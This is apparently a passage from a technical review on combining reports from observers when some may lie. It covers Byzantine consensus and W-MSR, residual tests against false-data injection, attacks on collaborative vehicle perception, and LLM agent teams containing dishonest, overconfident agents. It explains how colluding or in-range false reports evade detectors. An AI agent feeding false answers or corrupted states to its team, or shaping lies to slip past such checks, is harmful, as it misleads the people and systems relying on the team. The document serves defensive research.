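Agents may also respond to the number of others who agree, not just the proportion. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told agents built on another small model, Mistral 7B, how many of their contacts had shared a political post. The agents shared it at most 1% of the time when 2 out of 10 contacts had, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 out of 100 had. Forecasts based only on the proportion therefore mispredicted how posts spread, especially in networks where some agents had many more contacts than others.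 But the agents had instructions to maximise engagement, so they didn't necessarily believe the posts they shared.

Communication can also correct errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found no error correction among agents that worked separately, whereas agents that debated could challenge each other's mistakes. Performance levelled off at about 0.4 messages per turn.

### Three ways to learn from a stream of evidence

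Observers usually keep watching while they exchange messages, so each round brings new evidence as well as new messages. With linear pooling, each observer updates its own belief by Bayes' rule and averages the result with its neighbours' beliefs. With logarithmic pooling, each observer takes a weighted geometric mean of its own and its neighbours' beliefs, then multiplies that mean by the likelihood of its new observation.

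Mitra and colleagues proposed a third method, the min-rule, which doesn't average at all. Each observer keeps two beliefs. Its local belief $\pi_i$ uses only its own observations. Its actual belief $\mu_i$, which it sends to its neighbours, is

$$\mu_{i,t+1}(\theta)\;\propto\;\min\Big\{\pi_{i,t+1}(\theta),\ \mu_{i,t}(\theta),\ \mu_{j,t}(\theta)\text{ for each neighbour } j\Big\}$$

For each hypothesis $\theta$, the observer takes the lowest probability given by its own evidence, its previous belief or its neighbours' beliefs. It then rescales the results to add up to one. This rule is meant to let an observer who can rule out a hypothesis rule it out for everyone.

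Suppose the leopard is in the hollow, the reeds or the gully. After many looks, the reed watcher gives these places probabilities of (0.495, 0.01, 0.495), in that order, and the gully watcher gives them (0.495, 0.495, 0.01). Each has almost ruled out the place they watch and considers the other two equally likely.

| Rule, with equal weights | Hollow | Reeds | Gully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 49.5% | 25% | 25% |
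| Logarithmic pool | 78% | 11% | 11% |
| Min-rule | 96% | 2% | 2% |

The linear pool leaves the group no surer of the hollow than either lookout was alone. The min-rule keeps 0.495, 0.01 and 0.01, which gives the hollow 96% of the total. Multiplying the lookouts' probabilities would also give 96%, if they started from an even prior and their evidence is independent. If they keep exchanging beliefs without looking again, the min-rule's figure settles at about 94%, so they don't form an echo chamber in this case.

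### Why averaging dilutes expertise

Over many observations, the belief in a false hypothesis shrinks exponentially, and the rules differ in how fast. Write $K_i$ for observer $i$'s Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and the false hypothesis, which measures how quickly it could reject that hypothesis alone. The rates are

$$\text{logarithmic pool: }\sum_i \nu_i K_i\qquad\qquad \text{min-rule: at least }\max_i K_i$$

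where $\nu_i$ is the observer's influence, as before. The linear pool is no faster than the logarithmic one.

With the leopard in the hollow, the reed watcher's divergence between hollow and reeds was about 1.15, and the gully and thorn watchers' was zero. If the three have equal influence, the logarithmic pool's rate of learning is their average, 0.38. Each round then multiplies the odds against the reeds by about 1.5, although the reed watcher alone could multiply them by three. The pool is slower because the average includes two watchers who have no evidence about this question. Under the min-rule, all three lookouts reject the reeds at the reed watcher's own rate.

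Mitra and colleagues simulated five observers, only one of whom received useful evidence. At the theoretical rates, reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against the false hypothesis would take about 80 observations with the min-rule and about 400 with the logarithmic pool. Adding five more uninformed observers would double the logarithmic pool's figure to about 800 but leave the min-rule's unchanged. The simulations showed the same slowdown. When observers have unequal influence, the logarithmic pool's speed also depends on whether the informed observer is at the network's hub.

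A centre that received everyone's likelihoods could do better than any of these rules, because it could add the divergences. If ten lookouts with equally good and independent views all watched the reeds, the centre would learn at a rate of 11.5. Under either the logarithmic pool or the min-rule, the lookouts would learn at a rate of 1.15. So the min-rule has an advantage over the logarithmic pool when few observers can answer each question, but not when everyone is equally well informed.

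### When the lowest belief is wrong

The min-rule gives every observer a veto. If one lookout wrongly reports a zero probability that the leopard is in the thorn, everyone who hears this will also set it to zero. Rescaling can't restore a zero, so the thorn stays ruled out even if ten other lookouts can see the leopard there. A lookout who hasn't noticed that his binoculars have fogged over could do the same damage more slowly, by honestly reporting a lower and lower probability that the leopard is there.

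Mitra and colleagues prove that a run of misleading observations can't set off a spiral of ever lower beliefs in the truth if the observers' likelihoods are correct and no observation is impossible under any hypothesis. Under these conditions, an observer never has a reason to report zero belief in any hypothesis.

The rule also fails if the truth isn't on the list of hypotheses. Suppose a fourth lookout can see into the hollow, and the leopard has left the area, a possibility nobody has considered. Each lookout then rules out one of the four places, so none fits everyone's evidence. Because the beliefs must still add up to one, the group can become confident in a place for no good reason. Roughly speaking, the min-rule compares the strongest evidence any one lookout has against each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis for which that evidence is weakest. Mitra and colleagues acknowledge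 this limitation and point to an existing form of logarithmic pooling that finds the hypothesis that best explains the whole group's observations. That method would also give a wrong answer here, but it is more sensible when every hypothesis is only an approximation.

### How many liars a group can tolerate

Some observers may lie. Computer scientists call an observer Byzantine if it can send any message, including different messages to different listeners, and can coordinate with other liars. Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, give the classical necessary and sufficient conditions for all honest observers to reach exactly the same decision despite up to $F$ Byzantine members. The group must have at least $3F+1$ members, and the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of members whose removal would split the network, must be at least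 $2F+1$.

Three members can't tolerate one liar. Suppose A tells B "leopard", while C tells B that A said "no leopard". Either A told two different stories or C is lying, and B can't tell which. A fourth member, D, can help by also telling B what A said. If A is honest, at most one of C and D is lying, so B has at least two matching accounts of what A said.

The connectivity condition is similar. If a message can reach B by only two separate routes, a liar on one of them can alter it, and B can't tell which copy is true. With three routes, B still gets two true copies and can accept the majority version. Tolerating one liar therefore requires at least four members and a connectivity of three, and tolerating two requires at least seven members and a connectivity of five.

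These conditions guarantee agreement, but not accuracy. Pirani and colleagues point out that no network can detect a liar that misreports its own observation at the start and then follows every rule. The classical methods also require each member to know the whole network and do a lot of computation.

### W-MSR

Observers who know only their own neighbours can use a simpler method, Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced, or W-MSR. It is a trimmed average that each observer applies in every round, assuming that at most $F$ of its neighbours are liars:

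1. Collect the neighbours' values and compare them with your own.
2. Discard the $F$ highest values above your own, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$.
3. Discard the $F$ lowest values below your own in the same way.
4. Average your own value with whatever is left.

Suppose an observer at 10 has neighbours at 9, 11, 12 and 50, and $F=1$. It drops the 9 and the 50, then averages 10, 11 and 12 with equal weights to get 11. A plain average of all five values would have given 18.4. Unlike an ordinary trimmed mean, W-MSR never discards the observer's own value. An observer at 8 with the same neighbours would have no lower value to drop, so it would discard only the 50 and move to 10.

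A liar can still affect the result, but only within limits. If a liar's high value survives the trimming, the observer must have discarded $F$ values at least as high. There are at most $F$ liars, and one liar's value was kept, so at least one discarded value came from an honest neighbour, and the liar's value is no higher than that. The same argument applies to low values. The honest observers' values therefore stay within the range of their starting values, although they may end up anywhere in that range, not necessarily at the average of the starting values.

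### What kind of network W-MSR needs

Trimming can also prevent honest observers from agreeing. Suppose ten honest lookouts stand on two ridges, five on each. Each lookout can hear the others on the same ridge and one partner on the opposite ridge. The lookouts on one ridge all say 100 metres and those on the other all say 130. With $F=1$, each lookout discards the partner's value, so the two ridges never agree. Pirani and colleagues use this kind of network to show that high connectivity isn't enough to guarantee agreement. In this example, five lookouts would have to leave before the network split.

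The property that matters is $r$-robustness. A network is $r$-robust if, for every two groups of members that don't overlap, at least one group includes someone with at least $r$ neighbours outside that group. The two ridges fail this test for $r=2$ because each lookout has only one neighbour on the opposite ridge.

W-MSR is guaranteed to work if the network is $(2F+1)$-robust and no honest member has more than $F$ Byzantine neighbours. In such a network, if two groups disagree, at least one member of one group hears from at least $2F+1$ outsiders. Up to $F$ of these could be Byzantine and the trimming could remove another $F$, which leaves at least one honest outsider to pull that member towards the other group. But for every $F$ above zero, there is a $2F$-robust network in which W-MSR can fail.

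The guarantee needs a dense network. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, note that the robustness of a network of $n$ members is at most $n/2$, rounded up. For each member to tolerate one Byzantine neighbour, the group therefore needs at least five members, and to tolerate two, it needs at least nine. They had proved in an earlier paper that an $r$-robust network has at least $3r(r-1)/2$ links, so the five-member group needs at least 9 of its 10 possible links, and the nine-member group needs at least 30 of its 36.

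Checking the robustness of a given network is also hard. The problem is coNP-complete, and no known method is fast for every large network. A brute-force check compares every pair of non-overlapping groups of members, which means 28,501 pairs for ten members and about 100 trillion for thirty. Engineers can avoid the check by building a network from a design with known robustness, but moving robots may not be able to maintain that design.

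Relaying messages can reduce the number of links needed. In Yuan and Ishii's version, observers pass on each other's values together with the route each value took. The lookouts on one ridge would then hear about the other ridge from their companions as well as from their partners, and no single liar could be responsible for all those reports. A relay can alter the values it passes on, so the receiver discards the most extreme values that $F$ members could have sent or altered. Relaying requires more messages and causes longer delays.

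### A min-rule that tolerates liars

The ordinary min-rule lets a single liar veto a hypothesis, so Mitra and colleagues also designed a Byzantine version. For each hypothesis, an observer sorts its neighbours' beliefs and discards the $F$ highest and the $F$ lowest. It then takes the minimum of the remaining beliefs and its own local belief, and rescales as before. An observer with fewer than $2F+1$ neighbours relies only on its own evidence. If $F=1$ and one neighbour gives the truth a probability of zero, the observer discards that report.

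This rule needs redundancy for every pair of hypotheses. Unless every observer can tell the two hypotheses apart on their own, at least $2F+1$ of them must be able to. To tolerate one liar ($F=1$), the camp would need three lookouts who can tell the reeds from the hollow, three for the gully and three for the thorn. If each lookout can see only one place, the camp would need nine lookouts instead of three.

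The evidence also has to reach everyone. In any group of observers who can't tell the two hypotheses apart on their own, at least one member must have at least $2F+1$ neighbours outside the group. This condition is much easier to check than ordinary robustness. The check starts with the observers who can tell the hypotheses apart and repeatedly adds anyone who has at least $2F+1$ neighbours among those already included. If everyone is eventually included, the network meets the condition for that pair of hypotheses.

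Protection against liars lowers the guaranteed rate of learning, because the trimming may remove the strongest evidence along with the lies. The ordinary min-rule learns at least as fast as the best-informed observer, but the Byzantine version is guaranteed to learn only as fast as the least informed honest observer among those who can distinguish the two hypotheses.

Mitra and colleagues tested the rule on nine observers and three hypotheses. From the twentieth round on, one observer lied by always giving the true hypothesis a probability of 10% and each false one 45%. The linear and logarithmic pools didn't recover, but the Byzantine min-rule still led the honest observers to the truth. The test included only this simple liar, but the proof also covers liars who adapt and work together.

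All these guarantees depend on $F$, which the observers have to assume in advance. For a team of AI agents, the number of compromised members may be hard to bound, because a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others. Setting $F$ high to be safe makes observers discard more honest reports. Even $F=1$ can make them ignore a lone witness such as the thorn watcher.

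## Lies that fit the model, and how defences have performed

Trimming rules such as W-MSR only compare reports with each other. A combiner with a model of the world that specifies how the reports should be related can also compare each report with the model's prediction. This can expose a false report that isn't extreme.

### The residual test

Four lookouts are watching gazelles and ostriches at a waterhole. One counts the gazelles, one the ostriches, one the heads and one the legs. With 6 gazelles and 4 ostriches, accurate reports would be 6, 4, 10 and 32.

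Suppose the leg counter is asleep and the gazelle counter reports 9. The combiner now has 9 gazelles, 4 ostriches and 10 heads, which can't all be right. If it trusts the three lookouts equally, the best fit by least squares is 8 gazelles and 3 ostriches, which would mean 11 heads. Each report is one animal away from the value that the fit predicts, and these differences are the residuals. The residual test raises an alarm if their combined size exceeds a threshold:

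$$\|z-H\hat x\|>\tau$$

Here $z$ is the list of reports, $\hat x$ is the fitted state of the world, $H$ gives the reports each state should produce, and $\tau$ is the threshold. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) describes how electricity grids use this test to catch bad meter readings.

The combined size of the three residuals is √3, or about 1.7. If the counts were always exact, any residual above zero would prove that someone was wrong. But if honest counts are typically off by one animal, they produce a typical residual of 1, and 1.7 is not unusual. A threshold of 3 would cause a false alarm less than once in 300 honest counts, but a single false count would then have to be off by more than 5 animals to make an alarm likely.

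Larger lies can also pass if they agree with each other. Suppose the head counter colludes with the gazelle counter and reports 13. The reports of 9, 4 and 13 fit a herd of 9 gazelles and 4 ostriches perfectly, so the residual is zero. The test detects only reports that no possible world would produce, so it misses false reports that match some other possible world. The two phantom leopards at the crossings of the lookouts' bearings were undetectable for the same reason. Bi and Zhang mention an earlier experiment in which false data shifted a grid's estimated state by more than 50% without setting off the alarm.

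### How many corrupted sensors a combiner can tolerate

The combiner can detect from the reports of 9, 4 and 10 that something is wrong, but it can't identify who is responsible. Any one of the three lookouts could be lying, and each possibility implies a different herd.

| If the liar is the | Gazelles | Ostriches | Heads | Legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gazelle counter | 6 | 4 | 10 | 32 |
| ostrich counter | 9 | 1 | 10 | 38 |
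| head counter | 9 | 4 | 13 | 44 |

If the leg counter wakes up and reports 32, only the first row fits.

Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, prove the general rule for linear systems. Leaving out any known control inputs, such a system has the form

$$x(t+1)=M\,x(t),\qquad z(t)=H\,x(t)+a(t)$$

where $x$ is the state, $M$ describes how it changes, $z$ is the list of readings and $a$ is whatever the corrupted sensors add to them. At most $s$ sensors are corrupted, and they are the same ones throughout, but the amounts they add can be anything. A system is observable if honest readings over time are enough to work out its state. The theorem is that a combiner can recover the state exactly if and only if the system stays observable after losing any $2s$ sensors.

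The number is $2s$ because the liars could be different in each possible state. Suppose two states could both explain the reports, each with its own group of up to $s$ liars. The sensors outside these two groups are honest in both cases, so their readings can't distinguish the two states. This is impossible if the system stays observable after any $2s$ sensors are removed.

Conversely, suppose that removing some $2s$ sensors leaves two states that the rest can't distinguish. All the sensors together could then give the same reports in both states, if half of the removed sensors lied in one state and the other half lied in the other. The first two rows of the table are such a pair. Without the gazelle and ostrich counters, only the head counter is left, who sees 10 heads in both states.

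Any two of the four lookouts' counts are enough to determine the herd, so the four can tolerate one liar but not two. Suppose the gazelle and head counters falsely report 9 and 13, while the leg counter honestly reports 32 and the fourth lookout honestly reports 4. The explanation with the fewest liars is that only the leg counter is lying, so the combiner would reject an honest report. Tolerating two liars would take six different counts, any two of which determine the herd.

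In other words, at least $2s+1$ sensors must respond differently to any two rival states, the same redundancy the Byzantine min-rule needs. Shoukry and Tabuada point out that no method can recover the state once half the sensors are corrupted. Detecting corruption is easier than recovering the state, because the system only has to stay observable after losing any $s$ sensors. This is why three counts were enough to show that one of them was false.

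Watching for longer can provide some of the redundancy. If a leopard walks at a steady speed and three lookouts measure its position every minute, each can work out both position and speed after two readings. The three can therefore tolerate one liar. If one of them measures only speed, they can't tolerate any, because that lookout alone couldn't work out where the leopard is.

The theorem is less helpful in practice than it looks. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) explains that exact recovery is guaranteed only in systems without noise, and that small lies can pass as errors in a noisy system. Checking the condition directly also means testing every set of $2s$ sensors, or about 17 trillion sets for 100 sensors and up to five liars.

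### Signatures and protected instruments

The combiner needs less redundancy if it can rule out some kinds of lies in advance. Pirani and colleagues divide defences into preventing attacks, detecting them and enduring them. Cryptography is a form of prevention. A digital signature is a code that only the sender can produce but anyone can check, so a forged or altered message fails the check.

Signatures would have helped the group of three that couldn't tolerate one liar, because no member could have forged another's message. A member who told two different stories would have left signed proof of it. Signatures also stop one liar from posing as ten observers, if someone controls who gets a key.

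A liar could still resend genuine old readings. Dates inside the signed messages make this harder. Pirani and colleagues describe a further defence, physical watermarking, in which the operator adds a small random signal to the system's controls and checks whether the readings reflect it. Old readings won't reflect the new signal. Adding the signal makes control slightly worse.

Operators can also protect the instruments, for example with guards, cameras or tamper-proof communication lines. Bi and Zhang prove that protecting a set of instruments keeps a quantity safe from undetectable falsification if and only if those instruments alone are enough to determine that quantity. At the waterhole, protecting the head and leg counters keeps the numbers of both gazelles and ostriches safe. Protecting only the gazelle counter leaves the number of ostriches open to falsification.

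In Bi and Zhang's small example grid, six meters measure four unknown quantities, and protecting the right four meters is enough. One meter is on the only line connecting the grid's reference point to everything else. No other meter could contradict it, so the operator should protect it first.

A large grid may have several hundred unknown quantities, and protecting all of them takes at least as many meters, so operators may have to protect only the ones that matter most. Finding the smallest set of meters that protects the chosen quantities is NP-hard, but Bi and Zhang's approximate method takes seconds on a 300-node test grid, where an exact method may take days.

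Neither signatures nor guards can prove that a reading is true. A signature shows who sent the reading and that nobody changed it on the way. The gazelle counter can sign a false report of 9, and a guarded thermometer will read too high if someone lights a fire next to it.

### Vehicles that share what they see

Connected vehicles can share what they perceive, so one can learn about a car that a lorry hides from it. They send either lists of the objects they have detected or features, the grids of numbers that a neural network computes from a laser scan before it identifies any objects. Features contain more information, but a person can't read them. A corrupted sender can hide a real car or add one that doesn't exist, and the receiving vehicle has only a fraction of a second to decide which senders to trust.

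One approach is to compare the collaborators' features with each other. *GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this works well against a single liar but can fail badly against several. The tests used OPV2V, a simulated data set in which two to seven vehicles share each scene. With no attack, average precision was 0.91. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a system finds the real vehicles without reporting false ones. The attack in the table produces features that look normal.

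| Corrupted collaborators | No defence | LUCIA | ROBOSAC | GLST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

LUCIA, an older defence, gives collaborators higher trust scores when their features are close to everyone else's. When two collaborators were corrupted, their features were similar enough to raise each other's scores, even though each attack was prepared independently. The average score was 0.68 for honest vehicles and only slightly lower, 0.62, for corrupted ones. ROBOSAC looks for a group of collaborators whose combined result agrees with what the receiving vehicle detects on its own. ROBOSAC's score was lower with one corrupted collaborator than with two, for no obvious reason, so the comparison with it may not be reliable.

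GLST adds two tests to the comparison between collaborators. One focuses on places where the receiving vehicle detects something but can't classify it confidently, and the other checks whether the overall pattern of features there resembles the receiving vehicle's own. GLST gives low-scoring collaborators less weight instead of excluding them. It needs no extra messages, and He et al. call it lightweight but report no timings.

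GLST assumes the receiving vehicle's own data are sound. It may also penalise a collaborator for seeing something the receiving vehicle can't, which is the honest outlier problem again.

### When the vehicle's own data may be false

An attacker could interfere with the receiving vehicle's laser scanner, making its own view a poor standard for judging other vehicles' reports. In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the previous frame as the standard, since traffic changes little from one frame to the next. They measured similarity as the number of objects that match between two frames divided by the number of distinct objects across the two frames. It was about 0.8 in normal driving and rarely above 0.3 under attack.

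Their method, PRBI, splits the vehicles into two groups, including the receiving vehicle. It combines each group's features separately and compares the result with the last frame it accepted. If a group passes, every vehicle in it gets a credit. A random group contains none of $k$ corrupted vehicles about once in $2^k$ tries, so the share of passes gives an estimate of $k$:

$$k\approx\log_2\frac{1}{\text{share of passes}}$$

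If a quarter of the checks pass, for example, two vehicles are probably corrupted. The method marks the vehicles with the fewest credits as suspect and groups them together in later frames until its estimate of $k$ settles.

Yu and colleagues tested PRBI on another simulated data set, V2X-Sim, with two of five vehicles corrupted. With one common way of combining features, average precision was 0.81 without an attack and fell to 0.11 to 0.17 under three kinds of attack. PRBI raised it to 0.69 to 0.72. On average, PRBI recovered 79% to 87% of the lost accuracy, depending on the attack. A vehicle that ignored the other vehicles would have scored 0.56, so the defence preserved between half and two thirds of the benefit of sharing.

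PRBI needed an average of 2.5 checks per frame, compared with about 7 for two older methods. With five vehicles, it identified all the corrupted ones within about four frames on average, and in one setting it wrongly flagged 6% of the honest ones as corrupted. It was much slower in larger groups, where its estimate took about 100 frames to settle with 15 vehicles and up to 500 with 20, which is 50 seconds at ten frames a second.

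The method has to assume that the first frame is correct. If an error gets into an accepted frame, it becomes part of the standard for the next one, much as the Antarctic weather station's error got into the forecasts used to check it. PRBI also judges the whole scene at once. If a collaborator adds one nonexistent object to a scene of 20, the similarity is still 20/21, or 95%.

### False reports about a single object

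A collaborator that is right about 19 cars and wrong about one has a good average record, but the car it is wrong about may be the one coming towards you. SABER, the system presented in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), therefore keeps a separate trust score for each collaborator's reports about each object.

SABER first looks for persistent errors. For each collaborator and object, it keeps a running total that rises when the collaborator fails to report an object it should be able to see, or reports one that nobody else does. Suppose honest vehicles miss an object in 5% of frames and SABER is testing for a rate of 50%. Each miss adds ln(0.5/0.05), or 2.3, to the total, and each correct report subtracts 0.64, but the total never falls below zero. Correct reports can therefore cancel an occasional miss, while several misses in a row raise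 the total quickly.

If the total passes a threshold, SABER compares the collaborator's reports with the other vehicles' evidence. Let $q$ be the probability, based on that evidence alone, that the object exists. The report's consistency and the weight it gets are

$$v=\begin{cases}q&\text{if the collaborator reports the object}\\1-q&\text{if it doesn't}\end{cases}\qquad w=\lambda\,|2q-1|$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the system reacts. If the others are 95% sure that a car is there and the collaborator omits it, the consistency is only 5% and the weight is 0.9λ. If the others are at 50%, the weight is zero, so nobody loses trust over a question the others can't answer. The collaborator's overall trust can't exceed its lowest score for any object under investigation, so true reports about other cars can't make up for the lie.

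Liu and colleagues tested SABER on 688 cases from OPV2V, each with three to five vehicles, one of them corrupted. The results below are for tests in which vehicles shared lists of objects and the corrupted one lied about a single object for ten frames. MATE is an earlier system that keeps one trust score per collaborator.

| Type of lie | System | Liars flagged | Honest vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
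| Hiding a real object | MATE | 97.2% | 14.5% |
| Hiding a real object | SABER | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| Adding a false object | MATE | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| Adding a false object | SABER | 100% | 5.6% |

MATE did so badly on false objects partly because it counted the liar's own reports as evidence that the object existed. Liu and colleagues confirmed the effect by letting SABER count the liar's own reports too. At the same threshold, SABER then flagged none of the vehicles that added objects and only 5.5% of those that hid them. Adjusting the threshold restored most of the detections but produced more false alarms than the full system did.

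SABER also works when vehicles share features, though the receiving vehicle has to decode each collaborator's features separately. With a single target, SABER flagged between 49% and 88% of the attackers, depending on the attack, and fewer than 2% of the honest vehicles. The 49% is partly due to attacks that failed to change anything. LUCIA did better than SABER against one attack that disturbed the whole grid of features.

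A lie that lasts only one or two frames may be over before SABER reacts, and a liar who keeps switching targets leaves little evidence about any one of them. The tests also excluded vehicles that falsely claim they can't see an object. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that if only one honest vehicle can see the disputed object, the system may be unable to tell whether that vehicle or the one contradicting it is lying. When just two witnesses contradict each other, this limit follows from the $2s$ theorem, so a better algorithm wouldn't remove it.

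### Language-model agents that score each other

Teams of language-model agents face a similar problem, but their reports are usually written answers. In some methods, each agent states how confident it is, and confident answers get more weight. This works only if the agents report their confidence honestly.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, May 2026) proposes Self-Anchored Consensus, in which each agent itself judges the answers it receives. Every agent answers the question, scores its own answer between 0 and 1, and sends the answer, but not the score, to its neighbours. It then uses its own model to score the answers its neighbours sent. Of the answers that score lower than its own, it discards up to $F$ of the worst, and it revises its answer using the rest. The agents then exchange their revised answers and repeat the process.

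This resembles W-MSR, except that agents discard answers that look wrong instead of extreme values. It also works on a sparser network, because it needs only $(F+1)$-robustness. Its guarantees are weaker, though, because they ensure only that a surviving answer scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent, and the score is just the receiver's opinion of the answer.

Lee and colleagues tested teams of seven agents: four strong, two weak and one that gave wrong answers while claiming complete confidence. They set $F$ to 3 to allow for the weak agents as well as the dishonest one, and ran six rounds. The table gives the agents' average accuracy before and after discussion in which every agent could hear all the others.

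| Questions | Strong model | Trusting reported confidence | Receiver scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| 100 maths problems | GPT-4o mini | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| 500 maths problems | Qwen3-4B | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
| Five full commonsense test sets | Qwen3-4B | 46.7% → 34.7% | 46.9% → 48.9% |

The largest gap comes from a set of only 30 questions, and the gaps on the larger sets were much smaller. The averages also include the dishonest agent, which got almost none of the 30 right. Among the six honest agents, accuracy fell from about 81% to 17% when they trusted reported confidence, and stayed at about 81% when they scored the answers themselves.

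Receiver scoring also remained effective with a newer model. In a test on competition mathematics with four GPT-5.6 agents and three dishonest ones, the honest agents started at 100% and fell to 93% with receiver scoring and to 10% with reported confidence.

With seven agents and six rounds, this protection takes 91 model calls per question, compared with seven if each agent just answers. On the 30 commonsense questions, the strong agents started at 83% and ended at 82%, so one of them working alone would have done about as well with a single call. The benefit was larger on the 500 maths problems, where the strong agents rose from 68% to 72% and the weak ones from 42% to 55%.

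Lee and colleagues note that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them. Agents built on similar models may also share misjudgements, so they could all give the same wrong answer a high score. The experiments included only one kind of dishonest behaviour, and the dishonest agents did not try to write answers that would score well.

It was also easier to defend against false answers to these questions than against false reports about most of the world. Every agent had the whole question, so it could check a neighbour's answer by working through the problem. But the lookouts can only judge whether a report of a leopard in the thorn sounds plausible, and a careful lie may sound more plausible than an honest but surprising sighting.

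### Agents that can't agree on a number

Language-model agents may fail to reach agreement even when nobody lies and there is nothing to check. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of those numbers within 50 rounds. Every agent could hear all the others, and none had a reason to prefer any number.

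Of 600 runs without any dishonest agents, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of four. Telling the Qwen3-14B agents that some members might be malicious, when none were, lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four dishonest agents to a group of eight honest ones, agreement became even rarer. The dishonest agents mostly kept the group from finishing, a failure that a test of accuracy alone could miss. They seldom got the group to accept an invalid result.

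Both models are small and come from one family, so newer ones may do better. But when no agent lies, ordinary software could solve this task in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number it hears. A team that needs its agents to agree would do better to build in such a rule than to rely on discussion.

### Agents that exchange internal states

Agents can also send each other the internal state a language model builds up as it reads, instead of describing what they know in words. Brito and Baquero tested this on questions whose evidence was split among several agents. Each agent sent a coordinator a short written message and its internal state, and the coordinator gave the final answer.

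On 65 tasks adapted from HiddenBench, coordinators that received internal states gave exactly the right answer 33.8% of the time, compared with 23.1% for those that received only text. With so few tasks, this difference could be due to chance. But on 7,405 questions from another benchmark, accuracy rose from 24.4% with text to 45.0% with internal states. The internal states took up about 279 megabytes per HiddenBench task.

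Checking the written message missed corrupted internal states, because the text can look fine while the state is false. A filter for states with abnormal magnitudes caught crude corruption. Corruption designed to stay within the normal range never triggered the filter, and it cut accuracy on the HiddenBench tasks from 32.3% to 7.7%.

Brito and Baquero had more success with authentication. They gave each internal state a code that depends on a secret key, the sender's identity, the written message and the state itself. The coordinator accepted all 774 unaltered states and rejected all 295 altered ones. When it used only the accepted states, its accuracy on the HiddenBench tasks returned to 33.8%.

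When agents have different evidence, leaving one out can make the coordinator's answer wrong. In a separate test without any attack, the coordinator got 21 of the HiddenBench tasks right, but in 10 of those, removing just one agent could make the answer wrong. The code also protects a state only after the sender has produced it, so a dishonest agent with a valid key can attach a correct code to a false state, and the coordinator will accept it.

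## Giving observers a reason to report honestly

A combiner can reward observers for their reports and set the rewards so that honest reports earn the most. The reward may be money, influence over the result, or the reward signal used to train an AI model. This adds to authentication, which shows who sent a report, and redundancy, which limits the harm a few liars can do, since neither gives a liar a reason to stop.

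### When the truth comes out later

Suppose a lookout believes there is a 70% chance that a leopard is near the camp, and tracks will settle the question in the morning. If the camp fines the lookout the distance between the forecast and the outcome, counting a leopard as 1 and no leopard as 0, it rewards exaggeration. The lookout's expected fine is 0.42 for honestly reporting 70%, but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

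Squaring the distance fixes this. The expected fine for reporting $p$ is then

$$0.7\,(1-p)^2+0.3\,p^2=(p-0.7)^2+0.21$$

which is lowest at $p=0.7$. An honest report costs 0.21, a report of 50% costs 0.25 and a report of 100% costs 0.30. This is the Brier score, used here as a fine.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if, whatever the observer believes, reporting that belief has a better expected score than reporting anything else. Write $q(y)$ for the probability the observer gives to outcome $y$, and $s(p,y)$ for the score that a report $p$ earns if $y$ happens, with higher scores better. The condition is

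$$\sum_y q(y)\,s(q,y)\;>\;\sum_y q(y)\,s(p,y)\quad\text{for every report } p \text{ other than } q$$

The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the observer gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. It is harsher, because an observer who gives 0% to something that happens loses an infinite amount.

Strictly proper scores also reward effort. A lookout who repeats the camp's 10% prior for the thorn has an expected squared error of 0.090. With the usual 80% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate, a lookout who looks first can report 47% after a sighting and 2% otherwise, which lowers the expected squared error to 0.062. If the camp charges 1,000 coins per point of squared error, looking saves the lookout 28 coins on average.

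Rewarding observers for closeness to the group's average removes their reason to report honestly. Suppose the thorn watcher believes 47% and the other four lookouts say 10%. If the fine is the squared distance from the others' average, the watcher is fined 0.14 for saying 47% and nothing for saying 10%. All five could say 10% every night without looking and never pay a fine. A prize for the best forecaster can also reward misreporting. If nine rivals say 70% and a tenth forecaster agrees with them, the tenth does better by saying 71%, which wins the whole prize seven times in ten, than by saying 70% and sharing the prize ten ways.

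### Betting on a forecast

A proper score makes observers report their beliefs, but the combiner still has to decide how much weight to give each of them. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, let language models settle this by betting. Each model reports a forecast and a wager, and the combiner uses the wagers as weights. Once the outcome is known, observer $i$ receives

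$$w_i\,\big(s_i-b_i-c\,w_i\big)$$

where $w_i$ is the wager, $s_i$ is the observer's score, $b_i$ is the others' average score weighted by their wagers, and $c$ sets a charge that discourages large bets. The observer can't affect $b_i$, so an honest forecast is still best. The best wager is the observer's expected advantage over the others divided by $2c$, or zero if it expects no advantage. An older scheme had no such charge, so the best wager was either nothing or the maximum.

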